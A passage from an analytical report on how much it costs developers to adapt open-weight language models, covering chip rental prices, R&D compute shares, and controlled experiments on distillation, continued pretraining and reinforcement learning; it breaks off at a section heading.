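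The same list gives 1,350 chip-hours for a SEA-LION model with 9 billion weights, based on Google's Gemma, which can't be right. Training 9 billion weights on 200 billion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, so each chip would have had to run at more than twice its peak speed. If 1,350 hours is instead how long the eight-chip machine ran, the total is 10,800 chip-hours, or about $22,000, and utilisation is a plausible 28%. In that case, a reader who missed the error could mistake it for an eightfold saving.

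A model's total cost can also be spread across several developers. *AI's Never Just One Thing*, a survey of training costs hosted by Hugging Face, gives the example of VibeThinker, a small model for mathematics and coding from the Chinese company Weibo. Alibaba spent an estimated $410,000 on computing for the general base model and another $25,000 on a version specialised in mathematics. Weibo started from that version and reported spending $7,800, less than 2% of the total for the three stages. The same survey puts the cost of Olmo 3's larger model, which the Allen Institute trained from scratch, at about $2.75 million.

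A developer no longer needs its own machines to adapt a much larger model. In October 2025, Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a service that trains open-weight models on customers' data. Customers write the training procedure, while the company runs the chips and recovers from failures. Tinker started with 14 models. Two months later it opened to everyone and added Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion weights, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*. By October 2026 the company had added more than 20 models, according to its *One Year of Tinker* (2026).

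Together AI, a cloud company, publishes prices for similar work in *Pricing*. It charges for supervised fine-tuning by the number of tokens in the training data, multiplied by the number of passes through it. In late 2026 a million tokens cost $7 for DeepSeek-V3.1, $15 for Kimi K2.6 and $40 for GLM-5.2, a large model from Z.ai. A customer making three passes through 10,000 worked examples of 5,000 tokens each, or 150 million tokens in total, would pay $1,050 for DeepSeek-V3.1, $2,250 for Kimi K2.6 and $6,000 for GLM-5.2. Two passes through a dataset as large as the one DeepSeek used for its distilled models would cost about $129,000 on Kimi K2.6.

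These prices include the provider's profit and the cost of its idle machines, so they are better evidence of what an outsider pays than a company's estimate of its own costs. They cover only training on worked examples and preference tuning. Together AI bills its general post-training machines by time, at $11 an hour for each of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, discounted to $9 until mid-December 2026. The cost of reinforcement learning depends on how much of it the customer's task requires.

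### How much of the budget the final run takes

Companies almost never disclose what they spent on research before a final training run, but MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) had to reveal their total R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for each company's released models. They matched each spending period with models released one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's research before the model comes out. They also included an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

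| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share on final runs | Other R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The rest of the R&D compute spending went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. If the final run's share of DeepSeek's spending was in the same range, V3's $5.6 million final run would have been part of an R&D compute budget of $25 million to $58 million. This is only an illustration, because DeepSeek has not published its total.

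If followers can skip experiments by copying the leaders, they should spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax's higher share fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much. Both followers still paid for most of their own exploration, though copying may have saved them money that they then spent on more experiments.

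Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, and there are good reasons to agree. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost they could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers only what it paid to outside computing providers, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. The shares also measure spending, which understates the final runs' share of the FLOP because experiments waste more chip time.

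We can also learn little from the comparison about companies that adapt somebody else's checkpoint. MiniMax and Z.ai trained their own base models, as OpenAI did, so none of the three cases can show how much less exploration a company needs when it starts from an existing checkpoint.

### Why the cost is falling

Better methods are the largest cause of falling costs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the $6.7 million run in the example above would cost $1.1 million after one year. Post-training methods are improving as well. MiniMax developed a new RL algorithm for M1 that matched an established algorithm in half the training steps when tested on a smaller model.

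Running models is also getting cheaper, which matters to followers because RL and distillation consist largely of generating text. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by about a factor of three in eight months. The trend may overstate progress, because small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

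Chip rental prices, by contrast, did not lower costs in 2026. The usual assumption of $2 an hour for an H100 is now too low. In April the cloud company RunPod charged $2.49, according to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026). In early September the trading platform Ornn recorded $3.28, 22% more than a month before, 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Companies that couldn't get enough of the newest chips were turning back to old ones. In mid-October customers were paying an average of $2.74, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those two prices, V3's final run would cost $7.6 million or $9.8 million instead of $5.6 million. New generations of chips still lower the cost per FLOP in the long term, but during a shortage a small developer that rents may not get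 the saving.

Free base checkpoints have also improved. In July 2026 Thinking Machines released the weights of a model pretrained on 45 trillion tokens, with 975 billion weights, 41 billion of them active for each token, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). By the rule of thumb above, its pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times as much as V3's, and would cost $25 million under the assumptions of the first example. A follower pays only for the download and can start its own adaptation from a stronger model than it could have a year and a half earlier.

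Rented training has removed another cost. Before services like Tinker, a company that wanted to post-train a model had to hire an infrastructure team, find chips, set up the software and work out why runs crashed. These costs were largely the same for one model as for ten, so small developers gain most from a service that charges by use.

### What is still expensive

Failed runs rarely appear in published costs. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) does report them, for an open-weight model with 30 billion weights that was trained to reason in Cantonese. The successful run of the main RL stage took 1,223 chip-hours and the failed attempts another 775, almost 40% of the total. *LeAct* (2026) describes a project that trained language models to reason about games such as poker. The reported experiments used about 1,500 chip-hours, and the whole project, including failures and searches for good settings,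 used about 5,000. MiniMax's RL, which was on a larger scale, was also unstable at first, and the model did not improve until engineers found that it was calculating probabilities at one precision when generating text and at another when training. The $534,700 covers the three-week run that followed.

Renting chips doesn't provide training data either. To create R1's final dataset, DeepSeek used a program to check answers where possible and a model to judge the rest, filtered out unreadable reasoning, and had people verify some of the examples. MiniMax collected 41 kinds of logic task and built environments in which M1 could work on real software and have its code tested. Neither company published the cost of this work. Other developers can get some of this data from published datasets, but a company that wants a model for its own field usually has to produce its own examples and way of scoring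 them.

Staff costs are probably the hardest to see. *AI's Never Just One Thing* cites the American company Arcee, which says it trained Trinity-Large, a model with 400 billion weights, for under $20 million, including data and salaries. Arcee did not say how the money was divided. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an unfinished draft, puts the computing at around $10 million for training from scratch and around $10,000 for fine-tuning. It adds that computing can be negligible next to the cost of finding a use for the model, preparing the data and building tests. A few weeks of an engineer's salary costs more than $10,000 of computing for fine-tuning.

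AI models are starting to do some of this work. In November 2026 Thinking Machines had its new model, Inkling 2 Small, fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model. Inkling wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected its own mistakes, according to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026). The job took 4 hours and 17 minutes, cost $426 and cut Qwen's prediction error on new data by about 15%. Qwen3.5-4B is a very small model, and the company that chose this demonstration also sells the service. If the method works on larger models, the labour cost of adapting a checkpoint will fall as well.

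## Controlled experiments on distillation

A student model that takes a few hundred chip-hours to train is only worthwhile if it keeps a good part of its teacher's ability. Several research groups have measured how much it keeps by training students of known size on a known teacher's outputs.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best-known students are the smaller models that DeepSeek released with R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that about 600,000 of their 800,000 training examples contained reasoning, and the rest covered writing, role-playing and other general tasks. Epoch AI compiled the scores of the students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. MATH consists of competition problems easier than AIME's, and GPQA consists of science questions with four answer choices each.

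| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA | Share of gap closed, MATH | Share of gap closed, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | | |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 92% | 60% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 92% | 68% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 91% | 36% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 78% | 20% |

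The last two columns use the scores that the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives for the Qwen2.5 base models. The 32-billion-weight model, for example, started at 57.7% on MATH and 48% on GPQA. The shares are rough because the two companies tested under different conditions. DeepSeek also built its two smallest students on versions of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics, so their shares on MATH are somewhat too high.

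The results on the two tests probably differ because GPQA depends more on recalled facts. A MATH problem states nearly everything needed to solve it. The student has to apply known methods in a sensible order, notice mistakes and try again, and R1's worked solutions demonstrate how to do this. A GPQA question often depends on facts from chemistry, physics or biology that it doesn't state. A model gets most of its facts from pretraining, a smaller network can store fewer of them, and 800,000 examples add little. The later R1 student described above fits this pattern, since distillation raised its AIME score by ten points and slightly lowered its GPQA score.

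MATH also makes small students look stronger than they are, because its problems are too easy to distinguish strong models. R1 gets 2.7% of the problems wrong and the smallest student 16.1%, about six times as many. On AIME, where solutions are longer, that student scores barely a third of what R1 does, so size matters in mathematics too once the problems are hard enough. On GPQA, the student scores 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

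The students fell further behind R1 outside mathematics and science. In Alibaba's tests, R1 scored 71.6 on LiveBench, a mixture of reasoning, coding and language tasks, and its 32-billion-weight student scored 45.6. On Arena-Hard, which grades answers to open-ended requests, the scores were 92.3 and 60.8. A larger student that DeepSeek built on Llama, with 70 billion weights, did no better, at 60.6, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of about the same size, scored 81.2. The Llama student had learned to do mathematics mainly in the languages of its examples. It solved 70% of AIME problems in English but only 29.3% on a test that included the same competition in 55 languages, while R1 fell only from 79.8% to 73.5%.

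DeepSeek also ran large-scale RL directly on a model with 32 billion parameters. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that this model scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled student of the same size. A small developer with access to a strong teacher would therefore do better to distill from it first than to repeat its RL.

### What has changed since 2023

Two years earlier, distillation from commercial models had looked unpromising. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged these models' answers to be about as good as ChatGPT's, but in more targeted tests, the models showed almost no improvement on tasks that the training data did not cover well. As Thinking Machines summarises it, a student model can pick up its teacher's style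 and confidence without its factual accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from imitation.

They were largely right about base models, which have since improved a great deal. In Alibaba's tests, the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3 solved 20.5% of MATH problems, and the Qwen3 base model of the same size solved 60.8%. A student model that starts from Qwen3 already has much of the knowledge that its teacher's examples require.

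The 2023 students learned from at most 150 million tokens, mostly short answers. Epoch AI puts the data for R1's students at about 4 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many, and most of it includes the teacher's reasoning. As a result, R1's students match much of its accuracy in mathematics but fall far behind it on open-ended requests, where the 2023 students seemed strongest. The old warning still applies to knowledge, as the GPQA scores show.

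### Distillation during pretraining

R1's students were already pretrained, but distillation can also make pretraining itself cheaper. Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) found this in *LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, using Apertus, a fully open model family. Their teacher was the 8-billion-weight Apertus model, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The students had about 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion weights, and each was trained on 1.7 trillion tokens from the most carefully filtered part of the teacher's data.

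This was distillation in the strict sense. The researchers ran all the text through the teacher once and saved its 256 highest probabilities for every token, which filled 1.5 petabytes even after compression. Each student's training objective gave 90% weight to matching the teacher's probabilities and 10% to predicting the actual next token. All three students used the same saved probabilities, so each additional student was cheap.

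| Stage | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Original training of the teacher | 37 × 10²² |
| Teacher's pass over the students' data | 1.4 × 10²² |
| Student with 0.5 billion weights | 0.2 × 10²² |
| Student with 1.5 billion weights | 0.8 × 10²² |
| Student with 4 billion weights | 2.0 × 10²² |

The last four rows add up to 4.4 × 10²² FLOP. The paper's text gives 2.4 × 10²², which must be an error, because the same passage puts the total at just under 12% of the teacher's training compute, and only 4.4 × 10²² fits that percentage. The figures are also about half what the earlier rule of thumb gives, but the researchers count every stage the same way, so the ratios hold.

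The student with 1.5 billion weights averaged 56.7 on six tests, mostly of common sense. SmolLM2, an ordinary model with 1.7 billion weights, averaged 58.0 after training that took 5.6 × 10²² FLOP. The student scored slightly lower but took 2.5 times less compute than SmolLM2 if the teacher's whole pass is counted, and seven times less if the teacher's probabilities are already stored. The students also inherited the teacher's weaknesses in mathematics and in following instructions. After post-training, the largest student averaged 0.473 on a set of multilingual tests, against 0.521 for Qwen3's model of the same size.

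Panferov and colleagues compared their students with other developers' models. They did not report results for an identical student trained on the same text without a teacher, so some of the saving may come from the better text. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, included that control in a smaller experiment. They trained one student design, with 1.7 billion weights, on 50 billion tokens, both without a teacher and with each of 24 teachers. The teachers came in four sizes, from 0.7 to 8 billion weights, and had been trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens.

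Without a teacher, the student averaged 40.1% on 15 tests. The best teachers raised that to about 41.8%, a relative gain of 4.3%. The same model reached 41.9% without a teacher when it trained on 80 billion tokens, so distillation was equivalent to only about 1.6 times as much training compute. One of the two best teachers was the same size as the student but had trained on 300 billion tokens, which took six times as much compute as the student's run. Distillation therefore saves compute only when someone else has already trained the teacher.

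The strongest teacher, with 8 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, improved the student's score by only 2.8%. Lu and Liu attribute this to a mismatch between the two networks and to overtraining of the teacher. A teacher smaller than the student, trained on fewer tokens, still produced a gain of 1.3%, provided that the student learned mostly from the real text. These small gains call for some caution because the researchers tried six mixtures of the two training goals for each teacher and reported the best result for each type of test, which tends to slightly overstate every teacher's gain. This selection is less likely to explain why the strongest teacher was not the best, since it favoured that teacher too.

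### Longer reasoning or a larger student

Student models learn more from reasoning traces than from short answers, but the traces are 5 to 20 times longer, so training on them takes more compute. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, asked whether a developer should use the extra compute to train a larger student instead. Their teacher, the largest Qwen3 model, answered every prompt both with and without written reasoning, so the two training sets differed only in form. The students were Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, trained on 1.3 million general examples or 300,000 mathematical ones.

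Among students of the same size, those trained on reasoning scored higher than those trained on short answers in 28 of the 40 comparisons. On open-ended mathematics, the student with 14 billion weights scored 53.6 after training on short answers and 74.7 after training on reasoning, while the teacher scored 92.1.

The result changed when the researchers held compute constant. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-weight student trained on short answers did about as well as a 3-billion-weight student trained on reasoning, with a fifth of the training compute. On open-ended mathematics, the 7-billion-weight student matched a 1.5-billion-weight student trained on reasoning and took 1.6 times less compute to train. Training on reasoning was worth the extra compute only on open-ended tasks and only for students with at least 7 billion weights. Training first on short answers and then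 on reasoning, with a quarter to a half of the examples containing reasoning, produced most of the improvement for far less compute.

A larger base checkpoint costs no more to download than a smaller one, which strengthens the case for choosing the larger student. The remaining cost is running the model, and reasoning students often do badly on that too, because they write 7 to 15 times as much text per answer as ordinary students of the same size.

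Reasoning data substantially hurt the performance of the smallest students. A model with 0.5 billion weights that trained on mathematical reasoning scored 8.2 on general open-ended questions, compared with 31.8 after training on short mathematical answers. Its wrong answers were about twice as long as its right ones, and Boizard and colleagues found that small models often explored dead ends or restated the problem without making progress.

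### On-policy distillation

All of these students learned from text they had not written, a weakness that on-policy distillation avoids. Thinking Machines describes a simple version:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates, for each token, how probable it would have found that token at that point.
3. Each token gets a score, log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).
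4. Training makes tokens with low scores less likely.

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 1%, the score is −3.9. If both gave it 50%, the score is 0 and nothing needs to change. In one example, a small Qwen3 model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and ignored the fact that the ice would melt. The teacher's scores were lowest at the tokens where the student went wrong. The final answer was incorrect but got no penalty, because it followed from the preceding text.

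The method takes little compute for two reasons. The smaller student model generates all the text, and the teacher only has to process it once. The teacher can also score an unfinished answer, whereas in RL on mathematics problems an answer usually can't be scored until it is complete.

Alibaba compared on-policy distillation with RL while developing Qwen3, and Thinking Machines reproduces the figures. Both runs started from a model already trained on a teacher's written answers.

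| Training | AIME | GPQA | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| RL added | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation added | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

At $2 per chip-hour, RL cost about $36,000 and on-policy distillation $3,600, and the cheaper method also produced the better model. These figures exclude the cost of the RL already run on the teacher, which on-policy distillation relies on. Alibaba, for example, used RL to raise its largest Qwen3 model's AIME score from 70.1 to 85.1 before using that model as one of the teachers.

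Thinking Machines repeated the experiment on its own training service. It first trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on 400,000 worked solutions, which brought its AIME score to 60%. On-policy distillation on another 77,000 prompts raised the score to 70%. The company estimates the saving at 9 to 30 times, depending on whether the cost of generating the worked solutions is included. It did not run the method it was comparing against, but estimated that continuing with worked solutions would have required about 2 million of them in total, and assumed that RL would have cost about the same.

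The compute saving also applies only to the last ten points. The company's FLOP figures for the hypothetical longer run are four times those for the first 400,000 solutions, so they cover just the additional 1.6 million. If the first stage is added to both sides, the saving over the whole route from base model to 70% falls to about a factor of four. The teacher that worked best was the finished Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already made from the same base, so although the experiment tests the method well, anyone who wanted that capability could have downloaded the model.

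Smaller projects are cheaper still. *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (2026) reports that training a student model with 1.7 billion weights took 9 hours and 19 minutes on eight H100 chips, which would cost about $200 at the rental prices customers were paying in October 2026. Using text generated in advance instead of the student's own attempts cut the time to 3 hours and 34 minutes, so most of the cost came from having the student generate text.

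On-policy distillation can also help restore earlier skills that further training has weakened. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, which weakened the model's ability to follow instructions. The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher to restore that ability while keeping the new knowledge, as Hugging Face explains. An outsider can do this without the original pretraining data, because the downloaded checkpoint serves as the teacher.

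On-policy distillation from a weaker teacher can make a student worse. SIA-Lab, run jointly by Tsinghua University and ByteDance, tested a 1.5-billion-weight teacher that scored 51.3 on AIME after RL and a 7-billion-weight student that scored 56.7. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50. The lab then compared the teacher before and after RL and trained the student only on what RL had changed, which raised the student's score. If the result holds for larger models, a developer could run RL on a small model and transfer the improvement to a large one.

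### Compiler code and school mathematics

Two experiments with commercial teachers had very different results. The first, *PassNet* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), concerns a specialised programming job at the Chinese company Baidu, writing compiler passes. A compiler turns a neural network's calculations into instructions for a chip, and a pass is a rule that rewrites some of those calculations to run faster. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 write passes for 4,476 tasks, trying each task twice with up to 50 rounds of testing and revision. They then trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights on the 3,899 records of Claude's work that scored above a minimum.

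The score combines correctness with speed. A program with no optimisation gets 1, and a failure counts as about 0.1. The student rose from 0.139, close to the minimum, to 0.371. This closed 86% of the gap to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both scored 0.410, and 75% of the gap to its teacher, which scored 0.448. The student produced correct code for 48.8% of the test cases, up from 11.8% and about level with Opus 4.6.

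The student improved more at writing correct code than at writing fast code. The share of cases in which its code was both correct and at least as fast as the unoptimised program rose from 0.6% to 5.3%, which closed 55% of the gap to the teacher's 9.2%. No model did well compared with a standard compiler, which scored 0.706. A smaller student with 4 billion weights improved from 0.108 to 0.240, the same score as Z.ai's far larger GLM-5.1.

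Liu and colleagues do not give the cost, but the training cost can be capped from the number of tokens. Each record could hold at most 262,144 tokens, and the student went through the records five times, so it trained on at most 5.1 billion tokens. Even at the $7 per million tokens that Together AI charges for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1, training would cost about $36,000, not including the cost of Claude's attempts.

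In the second experiment, *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller student, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights. Its teachers were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which showed summaries of their reasoning rather than the full text. The two training sets contained about 5,000 problems each, one from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and the other from MATH.

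| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini's solutions | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude's solutions | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT's solutions | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The student's large gain on GSM8K started from a score of 0.8%, which probably reflects the test more than the model, since a base model has not learned to answer questions in a fixed format. In Alibaba's tests, the base version of the larger Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, scored 55.3% on GSM8K and 20.5% on MATH, close to what the distilled student reached. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the student learning to write out steps it could already perform, which training on final answers alone did not teach it. On MATH, where the student needed methods it didn't have, training on the commercial models' solutions raised its score one to five points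 above what training on final answers had achieved.

Several differences could explain why the compiler experiment went better. Its student had ten times as many weights and had already learned to reason and program. It also trained on complete records of a strong model doing the same job it would later be tested on, while the 3-billion-weight student trained on short summaries. A company that has a good base checkpoint and wants a model for one well-defined task is in much the same position as Baidu's researchers.

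### How small a student can be

Many commercial systems now consist of a model inside a harness, a program that calls the model repeatedly, tracks its progress and decides what to ask next. Copying such a system is harder than copying a model alone. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) built a teacher from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights and a harness that called it 85 times per problem, combining solutions from different branches into better ones. This teacher solved 43.6% of competition mathematics problems. A student of the same size, trained on the teacher's records and allowed one attempt, never got much beyond 36%.

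The researchers suspected that the student was too small. Letting training change more of its weights added only 2.2 points, but starting from a model with 4 billion weights closed the gap. They found the same pattern in networks of about 680,000 weights that learned to match brackets or solve a box-pushing puzzle. More data, longer training and different formats made little difference, while sufficiently large students matched and then passed their teachers. In an arithmetic test, longer written reasoning also worked.

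They also give a mathematical reason, using the problem of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way roads. A harness that keeps a list of the places it has reached can solve this problem by using the model only to check whether a road leads directly from one point to another. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a neural network of fixed depth that answers after only a little written reasoning cannot solve the problem for every map. The proof concerns the worst case as the maps get larger, so it doesn't establish how large a student must be to be useful. It does explain why training on more of the teacher's records can fail to help.

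This limit is less of a problem when the teacher and student are the same size and the teacher is better at one thing. According to Hugging Face, several companies now train separate versions of one model on mathematics, programming and other subjects, then use them as teachers for a single version. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten such teachers. A follower that wants to copy a large commercial system with a small model does not have this advantage, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

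### Several-fold, but probably not tenfold

Epoch AI estimates that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, based partly on models distilled from R1. Without distillation, a developer would need several times as much pretraining compute to match those models' GPQA scores and at least a hundred times as much to match their MATH scores. Epoch AI distrusts the MATH figure because the saving varies so much between the two tests, and it looks for evidence on broader ability.

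One such piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one of the improvements in its recipe, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. Another is OpenAI's "mini" models, whose speed suggests they have several times fewer weights than the models they learned from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, though the smaller model does considerably worse on some benchmarks.

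Token counts and weight counts both affect training compute, but Epoch AI warns that neither converts neatly into a saving. The controlled experiments on pretraining support a lower number. Lu and Liu's best gain was about 1.6, and the Apertus student saved a factor of 2.5, counting its share of the teacher's compute. But both used teachers that had only ordinary training. A teacher that has had months of expensive RL can offer a student much more than ordinary text does, so a several-fold saving is plausible for a follower with access to a leading model.

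Like other distilled models, OpenAI's mini models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use. They are often weak at recalling facts, as are the models distilled from R1. Epoch AI also notes that distillation can't replace large-scale RL, so a follower will probably still have to build RL environments.

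## Controlled experiments on continued pretraining and reinforcement learning

A developer with no stronger model to learn from can still improve a downloaded checkpoint by continuing pretraining on text from the developer's field, running RL on tasks from that field, or doing one after the other. The gain depends heavily on the checkpoint.

### The first estimates

The compute-equivalent gain comes from a 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, who estimated it for over a dozen techniques using published results rather than their own experiments. When an improved model beat a larger, unimproved one, they took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. For example, a model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so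 the gain was above 20.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of the original training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools | above 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to answer questions with a web browser | above 13 | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | about 10 | about 2.5% | unchanged |
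| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science, above 67 on mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |
| The same, plus taking the most common of many answers | above 6 on science, above 2,000 on mathematics | about 10% | above 16 times (science) or 64 times (mathematics) |

Further training on scientific text is the closest of these methods to continued pretraining, and it cost the most. The gain in the thousands is probably due more to the test than to the method. If unimproved models barely get better at a test as they grow, any technique that helps will look equivalent to an enormous amount of compute.

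Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure, and the models behind the figures are long obsolete. They also did not settle how the gains change as the underlying model improves. Recent experiments test this more directly by varying the base model and keeping the rest of the training fixed.

### Continued pretraining before RL

RL can only strengthen answers that a model already gives some of the time. In a common procedure, which *DeepSeek-R1* describes, the model answers each question 16 times, and a program gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then weights each answer by

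(its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, no answer scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A programming model that has never seen a software library will fail nearly every task that needs it, however often it tries. Continued pretraining on code that uses the library can get the model to succeed occasionally, and RL can then improve it further.

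The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how Cursor tested this link. Its engineers continued pretraining Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba, with three different amounts of compute. They then gave each checkpoint the same short period of SFT and an identical RL run. The better a checkpoint predicted text before RL, the higher its reward after a fixed number of RL steps. Three checkpoints of one fairly small model are weak evidence for a general rule. The experiment also doesn't show how much a developer should spend on the extra pretraining. On the full-size model, Kimi K2.5, the prediction error on Cursor's own code fell in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training, so each equal reduction took several times as much training as the one before.

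Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran a much denser version of the experiment. They could afford it because their models only played chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, taught them through SFT to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then ran RL on chess puzzles. A model got a reward only if it found every move of the solution. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, a simple formula fitted the results:

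score after RL = f(pretraining error) + g × log₁₀(RL compute ÷ reference compute)

Here f gives the score at a fixed reference amount of RL, and it rises as the pretraining error falls. The slope g is the number of points that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds. If g is 4 points, going from 1 unit of RL compute to 10 adds 4 points, and going from 10 to 100 adds another 4 but takes ten times as much additional compute.

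Pretraining improved both parts of the formula. Models with a lower pretraining error scored higher at the same amount of RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99, and models pretrained on more tokens had a steeper slope. A follower who downloads a better checkpoint therefore starts from a higher score and gets more from each dollar of RL. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-weight language model that they pretrained mostly on mathematical text. They treat the formula as a local approximation because it breaks down as a model nears the maximum score on a test. Nobody has shown that it holds for models a thousand times larger.

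### Is a teacher necessary?

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known test of whether a developer needs a teacher. DeepSeek took the base version of V3, skipped SFT and ran RL on questions whose answers a program could check. The model got credit for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. It made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches without being shown how.

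R1-Zero was much less useful as a product. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* compares it with the finished R1:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| IF-Eval (following exact instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 92.3 |
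| Aider (editing code) | 12.2% | 53.3% |

RL without demonstrations was enough for mathematics and science, where R1-Zero beat the finished model on GPQA. It did little for skills that its rewards did not measure. DeepSeek improved those skills without an outside teacher model. It had R1-Zero write solutions, had human annotators and V3 make them readable, trained the base model on several thousand of them, and then ran more RL with added rewards for helpfulness and for sticking to one language.

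The R1-Zero experiment was not fully independent of other companies' models. DeepSeek says that it deliberately put no synthetic data into the pretraining of V3, R1-Zero's base model, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The data also contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. R1-Zero shows that a developer can do without querying a teacher model, but not that the same training would have worked on a base model pretrained without any text from a stronger model. Any base model pretrained on the recent web is likely to have the same problem.

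### The limit set by the base

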